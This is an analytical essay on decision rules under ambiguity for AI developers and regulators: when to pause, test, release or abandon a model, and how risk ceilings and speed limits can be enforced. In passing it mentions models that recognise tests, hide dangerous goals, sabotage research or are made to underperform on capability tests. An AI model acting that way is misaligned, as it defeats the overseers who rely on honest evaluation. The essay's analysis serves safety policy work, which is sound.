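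The coin toss gives each colour an even chance, like the known urn, so it helps to show whether people were bad at probability. Of the 46 policymakers who avoided the unknown mix, 22 treated the coin toss and the known urn as equally good, as did 93 of the 133 students who avoided it. These people seem to have understood the calculation but still disliked unknown odds.

The fact that people dislike unknown probabilities does not show that they are right to. Critics argue that this dislike, called ambiguity aversion, can lead people to avoid useful information. Its defenders, including Gilboa, reply that expected utility may require more information than a person has.

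The urn with two experts is closest to the developer's problem, though AI experts are rarely so certain, and some of their evidence can be checked. The bets also offered only a possible gain, whereas the developer could suffer a very large loss. Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that a simple bet is very different from the decisions policymakers make at work. Some studies support the idea that choices in such bets predict behaviour outside the laboratory, but the evidence is limited.

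The experiments can also help developers choose between versions of the smooth model. With an exponential φ, ambiguity aversion stays the same when every payoff rises by the same amount. Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, found that it decreased as payoffs rose. If AI developers behave the same way, a company with large reserves would accept more ambiguity than a struggling one facing the same choice, even though the danger to everyone else would be no smaller.

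## Should a developer stick to its stopping plan as its beliefs change?

A developer that pauses for a year of testing can decide in advance what it will do with each result. But by the time a result arrives, the developer's beliefs will have changed, and it may no longer want to follow the plan. A developer is time-consistent if it still prefers the plan that was best at the start when the time comes to carry it out. A developer that updates a single prior by Bayes' rule is time-consistent, but one with a set of priors may not be.

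### How a range of probabilities moves

Suppose the developer's priors range from 10 to 60 percent, and it runs the test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safer ones. Under prior-by-prior updating, it applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the range. The table leaves out the 10 lost to the delay, which the developer cannot recover once it has run the test.

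| Result | Probability that the model is dangerous | Worst-case payoff from release | Choice under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10–60% | −36.4 | Pause and test |
| Clean | 2–25% | 36.8 | Release |
| Flag | 47–92% | −103.9 | Abandon |

The developer planned to release the model after a clean result and abandon it after a flag, and it still wants to follow that plan once it sees the result. After a flag, even the lowest risk estimate is above 43 percent, the level at which release stops being worthwhile.

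If the highest prior were 70 percent, pausing would have a worst case of −2.8, so the developer would abandon the model without running the test. But if it got a clean result without having to pause, its highest estimate would fall to 34 percent and it would release the model. These choices are consistent, because a developer with a single prior of 70 percent would make them too.

That match holds throughout the running example. Auster and colleagues point out that when one action has the same value whatever the facts, a maxmin decision maker behaves exactly like a Bayesian who holds the most pessimistic prior. Abandoning the model is worth 0 for either type, so the developer with priors from 10 to 60 percent acts as if its only prior were 60 percent.

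### How the worst case can switch sides

Problems arise when releasing a model and abandoning it could both turn out badly. Abandoning a safer model may deprive people of something they needed. A developer can account for this by measuring each outcome by regret, with a loss of 120 for releasing a dangerous model, 89 for abandoning a safer one, and none for the right choice apart from the loss from delay.

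Suppose also that testing runs month by month and can produce only conclusive proof of danger. If the model is dangerous, a year of testing finds proof 80 percent of the time, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.134 a month. Each month of delay loses 0.83. For a developer with a single probability p that the model is dangerous, another month is worthwhile as long as

0.134 × p × 120 > 0.83,

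or p is above 5.2 percent. Every month without proof lowers p. A developer that starts at 10 percent should therefore test for up to 5 months before releasing the model, one that starts at 30 percent for up to 15, and one that starts at 60 percent for up to 25.

A maxmin developer that considers every prior from 10 to 60 percent would choose a limit of about 19 months at the start. If the model is safer, the loss from 19 months of delay is 15.5. If it is dangerous, the expected loss is also 15.5, with 5.7 from delay and 9.8 from the 8 percent chance that the search fails and the developer releases the model. The plan therefore has the same expected loss under every prior in the range.

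After 19 months of testing without proof that the model is dangerous, the developer's estimates of that risk have fallen to between 1 and 11 percent. The developer can't recover the months already spent, and its remaining worry is that the model is dangerous after all. At 11 percent, more testing is worthwhile, so the developer breaks its plan and continues testing until its highest estimate falls to 5.2 percent, in month 25.

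At the start, the worst case for a 25-month search was that the model was probably safer and the search would waste a lot of time. In month 19, the worst case for releasing the model is that it is dangerous. The developer has learned nothing that its plan did not allow for, but it has moved from the low end of its range of risk estimates to the high end.

### Searching too long and stopping too soon

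Auster and colleagues analyse this problem for a decision maker who looks for conclusive evidence at a steady cost. She always searches longer than she planned if she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. If she does foresee it, she may stop early to avoid the long search.

She stops at random, with a small chance of stopping at each moment, which balances two worst cases. If she were sure to stop and act, the worst case would be that she had chosen wrongly, so she would want to search. If she were sure to continue, the worst case would be a long and futile search, so she would want to stop.

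In the regret example, a developer that foresees the problem has about a 2 percent chance of releasing the model in each of the first six months, even though it has found nothing decisive. After that, at most 19 months of searching remain, which is no longer than it originally wanted to search, so it tests without interruption until month 25.

| Developer | Longest search | Largest expected loss across the range, judged at the start |
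|---|---|---|
| Single prior of 30% | 15 months | 17.5 |
| Range of 10–60%, bound to its plan | 19 months | 15.5 |
| Same range, not bound, does not foresee its change of mind | 25 months | 19.6 |
| Same range, not bound, foresees it | 25 months, with an 11% chance of release in the first six if no proof turns up | 18.6 |

Because the maxmin developer cannot commit to its plan, it loses all the benefit of considering the whole range. By its own standard, it would have done better to follow its best guess of 30 percent.

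Few companies would let chance decide when to release a model. In this example, a developer that refused to randomise would search for the full 25 months. But Auster and colleagues show that when payoffs are symmetric and the range is wide enough, such a decision maker stops at one particular moment, even though she would have kept searching shortly before it and shortly after.

What "too long" and "too soon" mean for safety depends on the kind of proof the developer is looking for.

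| In the theory | Pause to look for proof of danger | Pause to look for proof of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive evidence | Tests expose a dangerous hidden goal, and the developer abandons the model | Researchers prove the model safe, and the developer releases it |
| A month without evidence | Danger becomes less likely | Safety becomes less likely |
| Searching too long | Release comes later than planned | The pause goes on after a Bayesian would have given up |
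| Stopping too soon | The developer releases a poorly tested model | The developer abandons a model it might have proved safe |

The right-hand column is relevant to proposals for a pause without a fixed end. According to PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, development should resume when it becomes possible to build provably safe AI. If no proof of safety exists, a worst-case planner could keep looking for one long after the search stopped being worthwhile. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international treaty, would presumably accept that outcome, but a company that expected it might stop searching early or never start.

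More ambiguity makes both errors more likely. Auster and colleagues find that a wider set of priors makes the earliest possible stopping date earlier and the latest one later. If the priors range from 0 to 100 percent, months of clean results do not change that range. The developer in the regret example would then have a constant chance of about 3 percent a month of releasing the model. If the model were dangerous, the developer would release it before finding proof of the danger 19 percent of the time.

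When evidence builds up gradually instead of arriving as conclusive proof, Auster and colleagues again find excessive searching near the point of decision and, if ambiguity is large and searching takes few resources, random early stopping.

### Choosing a set of priors that keeps plans consistent

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) instead restricts the set of priors so that the conflict cannot arise. Under its condition, called rectangularity, the set must contain every belief that combines one prior's chance of each test result with another prior's probability of danger after a result.

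In the earlier test with false alarms, an expert who starts at a 60 percent chance of danger expects a flag 52 percent of the time and thinks a clean result leaves a 25 percent chance of danger. An expert who starts at 10 percent thinks a flagged model still has a 53 percent chance of being safer. A rectangular set must also include someone who combines both of the first expert's beliefs with the second expert's belief about a flagged model.

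That person's view is strange because, by Bayes' rule, she must think that the test catches 67 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 43 percent of safer ones, although both experts agreed on 80 and 10 percent. Including her raises the largest expected regret of pausing to test from 28 to 49. Pausing is still better than releasing the model at once, with a largest expected regret of 72, or abandoning it, with 80.

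*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes the procedure as adding new experts to the original group until the set is rectangular. A developer that does this gets a consistent plan, but partly by giving weight to opinions that nobody on its panel holds.

Frank Riedel applied rectangular sets to stopping problems in *Optimal Stopping with Multiple Priors* (2009). As Auster and colleagues explain, this approach produces a single prior that is the worst case at every moment. The decision maker can therefore work backwards from the end, as a Bayesian would, and has no reason to revise the plan later.

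This kind of consistency also limits a decision maker's possible attitudes to ambiguity. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) show in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* that, in choices about consumption over time, it implies that aversion to ambiguity stays the same when every payoff rises by the same amount.

Several other decision rules have the same problem as maxmin or a worse one. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the smooth model needs a condition similar to rectangularity to stay consistent. Huang and Yu note that plans based on a weighted average of the worst and best cases can be inconsistent even with a rectangular set of beliefs. But they report that stopping plans remain consistent under the method used in robust control, which penalizes beliefs for their distance from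 a reference belief.

### When should a developer overrule its experts?

Epstein and Ji use a rectangular set to study how long to gather evidence before choosing between two hypotheses. They compare their decision maker with a group of Bayesians, each of whom holds one of the priors in her original range. When the two possible mistakes are equally bad, they prove two results:

- If every Bayesian would stop and choose the same action, she should do so too.
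- If every Bayesian would keep gathering evidence, it may still be best for her to stop.

A developer following this advice could accept its experts' unanimous recommendation to release or abandon a model, but would not have to accept a unanimous recommendation to keep testing. In the running example, the two mistakes result in losses of 120 and 89. Epstein and Ji suspect that their results extend to unequal losses like these, but have not proved it.

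Each Bayesian is confident about her own prior, and so about how informative the evidence is likely to be. The decision maker with a rectangular set of priors is less confident, for the reason the combined expert illustrates. A developer that wants to be robust will therefore overestimate the value of more testing if it asks each expert separately whether testing is worthwhile.

Ambiguity can even make it best to gather no evidence. In one of Epstein and Ji's examples, a player knows that either 37.5 or 62.5 percent of the balls in Ellsberg's unknown urn are red. If she puts the probability of the higher figure between 48 and 52 percent, she pays for evidence before betting. If she puts it between 47.5 and 52.5 percent, she pays for none and bets on the known urn. When the range is narrow enough that she does pay for evidence, widening it makes her gather evidence for longer.

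Surprisingly, a slightly wider range of risk estimates can turn a safety team that wants more evidence into one that wants none. Epstein and Ji explain that when a player starts with more ambiguity, only a long search could change her mind, and beyond a certain point that search is not worthwhile. Their player has a safe alternative in the known urn. A developer has a similar alternative only if abandoning or shelving its model is safe.

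### Acting before an unknown deadline

So far, the developer has chosen when to stop looking for evidence. It might instead be trying to act before an unknown deadline. Auster and Kellner (2023), in *Timing Decisions under Model Uncertainty*, study a decision maker who gains by waiting but loses the benefit if she waits too long. Experts give her different estimates of how much time is left.

Suppose a developer that keeps scaling could pause today and retain benefits worth 60, and that each further month adds 10. If it becomes too late to pause safely, it keeps nothing. The developer should continue as long as

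10 > monthly hazard × benefits so far.

An expert who puts the hazard at 0.05 a month would pause after 14 months, when the benefits reach 200. An expert who puts it at 0.10 would pause after 4 months, when the benefits reach 100. Auster and Kellner show that if the experts disagree only about the deadline, a maxmin decision maker acts as soon as acting is best under any one estimate. So the developer should pause after 4 months, no matter how many other experts would wait.

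This resembles an argument that PauseAI uses to support pausing now and attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The argument is that when a deadline is uncertain, one should take the action that would be best under the shortest deadline.

A developer in a race could use the same theorem to justify an early release. Auster and Kellner give the example of a start-up that can improve its product and make it safer by waiting, but may lose the market to a competitor. Suppose that launching first is worth 60 today, each month of further work adds 10, and experts put the hazard of a rival's launch at 0.05 or 0.10 a month. By the same calculation, the developer should release its model after 4 months.

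The theorem therefore supports pausing early if the deadline is the arrival of danger, and releasing early if it is a rival's launch. It cannot resolve the choice for a developer that faces both deadlines, because meeting one might mean missing the other. It also assumes that acting in time secures the benefit, but a pause would not if the danger came from models already in use, nor would a release if the model itself might cause a catastrophe.

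Even with a single deadline, a worst-case planner may act earlier than she originally wanted. Auster and Kellner give the example of two experts who agree on the average time left but disagree about how much it could vary. At first, the expert who expects more variation sees the greater risk of an early deadline. If the early period passes safely, the expert who expects less variation thinks the deadline is approaching fast, and the planner switches to that expert's estimate. This problem does not arise if one expert's estimate of the hazard is the highest at every moment, as in the calculation above.

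Disagreement about the value of pausing can reverse the result. Suppose the expert with the lower hazard also thinks that pausing is worth 10 less at every date. Pausing today then looks worst by his estimate, which also implies that there is still plenty of time. A developer that decides afresh each month waits until month 15, when he would pause. If the developer foresees this long delay, it pauses after about seven and a half months to avoid it.

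As the disagreement about the value of a pause shrinks towards zero, the pause date approaches 4 months for the developer that looks ahead and 14 months for the one that doesn't. Even a very small disagreement can therefore undo the case for pausing early, unless the developer plans for its own tendency to delay.

A developer might also drop estimates that fit its experience badly. Auster and Kellner consider a rule that keeps an estimate only if the record so far is nearly as likely under it as under the best-fitting estimate. With a cut-off of 90 percent, the developer in the example would discard the higher hazard after two months without a disaster and then wait until month 14. Two such months are very weak evidence of safety, so a developer should be slow to discard a pessimistic estimate because of them.

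### Are these changes of mind irrational?

In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) regard such behaviour as a reason to reject the view that ambiguity aversion is rational. They argue that ambiguity aversion leads people to refuse useful information and to let irrelevant sunk costs influence their choices. They also object that the theory's "beliefs" cannot serve the usual purpose of beliefs, because the theory lacks a useful account of how to update them.

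The running example can easily produce a case where the developer refuses free information. Suppose the developer is confident that its model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, so release is worth 26.3. A new probe of the model's internal workings will give a high or a low reading with equal probability. One reading means a 50 percent chance of danger and the other means 10 percent, but nobody knows which reading means which.

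Whatever the probe shows, the developer's range becomes 10 to 50 percent. Release then has a worst case of −15.5, so under maxmin the developer abandons the model. Either result is bad news, so a developer that foresaw this would rather not use the probe, even for free. A Bayesian who thought the two interpretations equally likely would stay at 30 percent and release the model. Auster and colleagues acknowledge that critics have faulted prior-by-prior updating for such cases, although such cases do not occur in their model.

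Past commitments can affect the decision in a similarly odd way. With priors of danger from 10 to 60 percent and no option to test, a maxmin developer abandons the model. Suppose it had earlier bought a contract that pays 200 if the model is dangerous, whether or not it releases the model. The contract doesn't change which choice is better if the model is dangerous, or which is better if it is safe. But the worst-case expected payoff is now 83.6 for release and only 20 for abandoning, so the developer releases. It switches because the old contract happens to offset the loss from releasing a dangerous model.

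Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a sensible habit applied in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, somebody offering a bet on an unknown urn may have rigged it. On their account, avoiding such bets is a good rule of thumb, and theorists can explain the choices without changing the foundations of rational choice. The explanation applies less clearly to AI, where the odds can be unknown even if nobody has rigged anything.

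Nehring (2009) agrees in his reply, *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. He argues that a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for robustness, and that robust choices can properly depend on context and violate the usual consistency requirements. If he is right, a change of plan does not by itself show that a developer has made a mistake.

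Epstein and Ji are less tolerant of rules that produce inconsistent plans. They see no good reason to advise people to adopt such a rule and then outmanoeuvre their future selves. This is an objection to recommending the random stopping in Auster and colleagues' model, which they present as a description of behaviour, not as advice.

The critique does not give a developer reason to trust a single prior either. In *Rejoinder*, the critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit the founders of the ambiguity literature with exposing real weaknesses in the Bayesian approach, which does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how to form one. A developer that chose 30 percent just to avoid inconsistency would have a consistent plan with little evidence to support it.

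### When a binding commitment is better than fresh judgement

A developer with a single prior gains nothing by binding itself to a stopping plan, because it will want to follow the plan anyway. The same is true of a maxmin developer if abandoning the model has a fixed value. In the regret example, however, a binding plan reduces the largest expected loss from 19.6 to 15.5.

The developer has to weigh that gain of about 4 against the chance of a surprise. Epstein and Ji's defence of time consistency covers only events that the plan allowed for, and they say that a decision maker can and should reconsider after something unforeseen. Suppose an unbreakable plan would force the developer to release a model in month 19 even after discovering that release would be a mistake, with a loss of 120. A 3.4 percent chance of such a discovery would cancel the gain from the commitment.

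A better commitment sets out how the developer will respond to results it can foresee, and lets it revise the plan if something unforeseen happens. Before testing starts, the developer would write down how long the test will last, which findings would lead it to release or abandon the model, and whose estimates it will use. It would not revise this plan just because another month had passed without proof of danger, but it would have reason to if it discovered that the model could recognise the test.

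Fixing the estimates in advance matters because a developer under pressure could otherwise choose among them later. If its priors ranged from 5 to 60 percent, a flag would raise them to between 30 and 92 percent. Under maxmin, the developer would still have to abandon the model. But if it then decided that only its most optimistic expert was credible, it could release the model and claim to be following the evidence.

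The commitment should also make it harder to end a pause early than to extend one. In the regret example, extending the search from 19 to 25 months loses only about 5 even if the model is safer, while releasing a dangerous model loses 120. A developer could therefore let its safety team extend a pause on fairly modest new evidence, but require outside approval to end one early. Without an outsider who can refuse, the developer can rewrite the rule when it is time to follow it, as developers have already done with some of their pause commitments.

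## Which pause rules can be guaranteed to work when key facts are unknown?

An outsider who can refuse to end a pause early needs a rule to enforce, and someone has to write that rule before all the important facts are known. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. A regulator can't see everything a developer has learned about its own model, or how much the developer would gain by going ahead. A rule guarantees a result only if the result holds in every case the rule's writer can't rule out.

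Suppose the developer in the running example learns that its model is the dangerous type, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The developer promises to cut that risk to 5 percent before release, and to delay release by no more than a year. Going from 20 to 5 percent means halving the risk twice. If safety research halves it every six months, the developer can keep both promises by releasing the model after a year. If each halving takes a year, the risk will still be 10 percent at the deadline, and the developer can't keep both.

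| What the developer does | Payoff if the risk halves every 6 months | Payoff if it halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Releases after a year, whatever the risk | 35 | −20 |
| Releases once the risk is down to 5% | 35 | 25 |

Waiting for the risk to fall is never worse in this example, but only because no rival could overtake the developer in the second year.

### Four ways to slow a developer down

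In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four rules that the US government could impose on leading AI companies:

- Pause: a company stops improving its models, for example by using all its computing power to serve customers.
- Compute floors: a company uses at least 70 percent of its computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
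- Lagged research models: a company may use AI to help with its AI research only if that AI finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Risk ceiling: a company may impose no more than, say, a 1 percent existential risk each month, as judged by independent assessors.

The group sees the pause as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation. It considers the risk ceiling the best rule in principle, because a ceiling slows a company only when slowing reduces the danger. If a company caught its model trying to sabotage research, a risk ceiling would give the company a reason to withdraw that model, while a compute floor would not.

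A ceiling of 1 percent a month is still very high. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The AI Futures Project chose the 1 percent ceiling for the same takeoff scenario as its disputed 75 percent estimate. It thinks a ceiling could reduce that risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models.

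### How long does it take to get under a ceiling?

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. In his model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger at any moment is

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S),

where S is the company's stock of safety knowledge. Treating knowledge as a stock means that lessons from today's model also protect against later ones. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from every model that follows.

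Each month, research adds

a × 0.086 × y

to the stock. Here y measures effort and a measures how productive safety research is. Gan chose 0.086 so that, when a is 1, a year's pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. At that "fitted" productivity, a month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. The company normally gives safety research 5 percent of its computing power, which makes y equal to 1. Giving it everything raises y only to 2.74, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns.

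Without any safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, so the final hazard is about 57 times too high. To bring it under the ceiling, the company needs a stock of at least

S = ln(2.82 / 0.0492) = 4.05,

which is 5.8 halvings. Even if the company put all its computing power into safety, it could add only 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity. The minimum learning time is therefore

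4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months.

The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and the company can use up its 12-month lead, so it has 30 months in all. If the productivity of safety research were less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times the fitted value, the company could not keep both promises on any schedule.

A regulator would therefore need evidence that an ordinary month of safety research removes at least 4.8 percent of all later danger, and nobody has such evidence. By the same formula, lowering the ceiling to exactly 1 percent per company would raise the threshold from 0.57 to 0.64. Keeping the original ceiling but shortening the lead from a year to six months would raise it to 0.72.

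### Learn, then replay

The minimum learning time assumes that the company can put everything into safety research and still finish its final model. Gan therefore proposes a schedule that a company could actually follow, called "learn, then replay". For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and makes no advance in capability. It then follows its original development schedule, a year late.

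This works well because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. A year later, the company can do the same capability research with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent, and it uses the other 87.5 percent for safety.

The plan needs a stock of 4.74 instead of 4.05 because the company is still advancing when it finishes the last model, and step hazard then doubles the danger. At 0.69 times the fitted productivity, the stock grows by 1.96 in the first year and 2.78 in the next 18 months, which is just enough. If the lowest possible productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan's results do not show whether any plan can guarantee both promises.

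If productivity is 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75 percent chance at full speed, but that figure assumes the fitted productivity, at which the plan leaves a 2 percent chance.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years, but they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The model assumes that computing power keeps doubling throughout, but a real company with no customers would need investors or a government to pay for that growth.

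Better evidence would greatly reduce the loss from keeping the promise. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the company could spend 7.5 months learning and then continue to serve customers. The loss over five years would fall to 4.1 percent, although customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years. This plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity, because it builds up only as much safety knowledge as the ceiling requires.

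All these plans depend on early lessons remaining useful. If half of the knowledge became obsolete as capability rose, learn-then-replay would need productivity to be 1.07 times the fitted value, so a company could not rely on it even if the fitted value were correct.

### Fixed dates or fixed danger

Pauses, compute floors and lagged research models determine how fast a company can advance, so the regulator can predict the delay but not how much safer the models will be. A risk ceiling limits the risk itself, which makes the level of safety predictable but leaves the length of the delay uncertain. In Gan's simulations, halving the productivity of safety research raises the delay under the ceiling from 12 months to at least 25.

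The table shows the chance of catastrophe under each rule. Every rule uses up a year of lead, and Gan rescales the underlying danger so that the risk at full speed is always 75 percent.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of that |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Compute floors | 16% | 60% |
| Pause, with capability research's share going to safety | 20% | 54% |
| Pause, with everything going to customers | 63% | 69% |
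| Risk ceiling | 65% | Over 99% |
| Lagged research models | 68% | 87% |

The ceiling does badly because the simulated company complies with it by developing at full speed until it reaches the limit in month 13, then slowing down just enough to stay there. Learn-then-replay stays within the same ceiling but leaves a risk of 2 percent instead of 65 percent.

A company can stay under a monthly hazard ceiling and still run a large total risk, because hazards add up. A company that kept its hazard at exactly 0.0492 a month for 30 months would have about a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. When safety research is weak, the company has to spend even longer with dangerous models while it waits to learn enough to advance. The AI Futures Project's hope of getting down to 40 percent therefore depends on companies preparing well before they reach the limit. A regulator could encourage this by capping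 the total hazard over the whole period, which would also limit the probability of catastrophe directly, as Gan notes.

### When does an early pause beat a late one?

The AI Futures Project worries that fixed compute shares slow companies down at the wrong time. Most of the extra months come while models are still fairly weak, but time may be more valuable later, when smarter models can help with safety research.

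Gan calculates the value of pausing for a month, measured in hazard avoided, as approximately

m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model while development stands still. At the start of the takeoff, with safety research at its usual share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value falls as the company advances, because less danger lies ahead and the current model is more dangerous. After month 16, a pause of this kind does more harm than good.

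Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and lessons from them might stay useful longer. The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in which computing power moves from capability research to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
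|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | Month 9 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades. Even then, pausing at once gives up only 3 points. If productivity stays the same and all the knowledge lasts, waiting until month 9 gives up about 9 points, by Gan's formula. A developer that doesn't know which case it faces would therefore keep its largest possible regret smaller by pausing at once than by waiting until month 9.

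In practice, a late pause also leaves little room for error, because three quarters of the danger in the scenario falls in the last three months of the takeoff. The AI Futures Project itself warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached the milestone for pausing, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

A pause can help even if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 points, because computing power keeps growing and the company later spends less time at each dangerous stage. Compute floors raise the risk by 5 points and lagged research models raise it by 17, because both mostly add time with dangerous models. But the benefit of the pause disappears if rushing through the later stages is dangerous. The AI Futures Project fears that computing power left unused during an international agreement could cause a very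 fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

### How far to trust these numbers

The length of the takeoff, the 75 and 40 percent risks and the one-year lead all come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them as an example. Gan assumes that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and uses this assumption to set the productivity of safety research. The "fitted" value is therefore based on one group's guess, and 0.57 is a fraction of that value.

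The thresholds don't depend on the 75 percent risk at full speed, as long as the ceiling falls along with the risk. If that risk were 10 percent, Gan would still get thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69, but with a ceiling of 0.0037 a month instead of 0.0492. A takeoff lasting 36 months lowers the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.59 because the company has more time to learn. Under learn-then-replay, customers then lose 43 percent of five-year services.

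The model also assumes that the company follows the rule and that the danger ends once the company has built the final AI model. It represents the rival only by a fixed lead, so the rival cannot speed up in response to a pause. The paper is a preprint, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code.

The argument for a minimum learning time is more reliable than any of the figures. Meeting a tight ceiling on risk requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge, and a deadline limits the time to acquire it. A developer that promises to meet both the ceiling and the deadline should say which promise it will break if research is too slow.

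### When the developer knows more than the regulator

A regulator may also be unsure what a developer has learned or wants. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 for the company in the running example but 1,000 for society. Releasing the safer type is then worth 94 to the company, and releasing the dangerous type is worth −20. If the company put the probability of danger at 60 percent, it would still release its model, because it would stop only at 82 percent, while society would want it to stop at 43 percent.

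In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that gives society the best result in the worst case, whatever a company has learned about its technology. In their model, the company decides in each period how far to scale up the technology, and it cannot scale back down. The technology is either beneficial or harmful. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it gives more weight to gains or less weight to losses than society does. The regulator can tax or subsidize the company, or forbid it to go beyond some level.

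The best policy is surprisingly simple. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology in each period if it were in charge and had only its own evidence. It solves

maximise the expected sum over periods t of β^(t−1) × society's payoff at the level reached in t,

where β is slightly below 1 if later benefits count slightly less. The solution becomes a cap. Below the cap, the company pays nothing and can do as it likes, but it may not go above it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit, because the cap limits growth in each period and changes as the regulator learns. If the regulator wants to see more evidence, the cap stays where it is, which amounts to a pause for a company that has already reached it.

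A single release shows why the cap gives a guarantee. If the regulator puts the probability of danger at 30 percent, it would release the model itself, for an expected payoff of 26.3, so it allows the company to do so. There are three possibilities:

- If the company knows nothing more than the regulator, it releases the model, and society expects 26.3.
- If the company has private evidence but would release the model whatever that evidence showed, society still expects 26.3 on average.
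- If the company holds back, its evidence must be bad enough to deter even a company that bears only half the loss. Society is then better off than if the company had gone ahead.

Before anyone knows what the company has found, society's expected payoff is therefore at least 26.3. If the regulator puts the probability at 60 percent, it forbids release, which guarantees a payoff of 0.

This guarantee can mean missing a good opportunity. A company that had privately run a perfect test would release only the safer type, which would be worth 35.6 to society on average. But the regulator can't distinguish that company from one that has learned nothing and wants to go ahead, which would be worth −36.4 to society.

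A tax could do better if the regulator knew the company's preferences. A charge of 45.5 for releasing the model would make the company in this example stop at 43 percent, as society would want. But a company that stood to lose only 200 in a catastrophe would pay the charge and release the model even at 60 percent, whereas the cap works for both companies.

The proof for many periods is harder because a company might hold back just to learn more. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society shares in the option value of waiting.

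### Why the cap survives changes of mind

A regulator might announce a good policy and later want to change it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, switching to any other policy that does better against some possible companies would do worse against others. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best worst-case result for every kind of company.

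To see why other policies fail, suppose the regulator keeps the same cap but also pays companies that develop all the way up to it. At the start, this could give the same guarantee as the cap alone. But once development was under way, the regulator would want to cancel the payment and keep only the cap, because companies would then be more willing to stop if they found bad news.

In this model, the regulator begins with a single probability that the technology is harmful and updates it by Bayes' rule. The regulator's only ambiguity is about the company. The result therefore does not solve the problems of a developer or regulator with a range of priors. If the regulator's experts put the danger at anything from 10 to 60 percent, the theorem doesn't determine whose estimate should set the cap.

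The speed limit extends an earlier result by the same economists. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, a company learns mainly by developing the technology further, and the best policy is a fixed entry fee and a hard quota on development. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this policy to a regulatory sandbox, a protected space for experiments, with a quota that changes only when the regulator's beliefs change.

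That paper also gives an example of how large the losses can be without a quota. The company's gains and losses grow in proportion to the scale of the technology, while society suffers an additional harm that grows with the square of the scale. A company with slightly favourable evidence would expand as far as it could, and the expected loss to society would have no limit. A constant tax on development may not prevent this, because the company may become just optimistic enough to keep paying it.

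The newer paper adds learning from the passage of time, so the regulator has a reason to keep the cap fixed for a while. It also excludes fee revenue from society's payoff. The regulator in the earlier paper counted that revenue as a benefit, so it could allow more development than it would otherwise have chosen.

Koh and Sanguanmoo say that their result still holds if researchers can make a harmful technology safe over time. But to set the cap, the regulator would then need to know how quickly researchers can do this, which is close to the unknown in Gan's model. A speed limit therefore protects against a company's hidden knowledge and preferences, but not against overestimating what safety research can achieve.

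### What does an outsider have to observe?

A guarantee also requires someone to check that the company is obeying the rule. The table combines the requirements Gan lists with what a speed limit would need. Most of the weaknesses it lists come from the AI Futures Project.

| Rule | What an outsider must observe | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with everything going to customers | That no computing power trains or improves models | Produce training data in advance for later use |
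| Pause with safety research | That capability research has stopped and safety research is what it claims to be | Present capability research as safety research |
| Compute floors | How the company divides its computing power, and its published safety research | Use customers to produce training data |
| Lagged research models | Which models help with AI research | Claim an exemption for testing or safety work |
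| Risk ceiling | The hazard itself | Persuade the assessors that its models are safe |
| Adaptive speed limit | How far the company has scaled up, including models it uses only internally | Make a model perform badly on capability tests |

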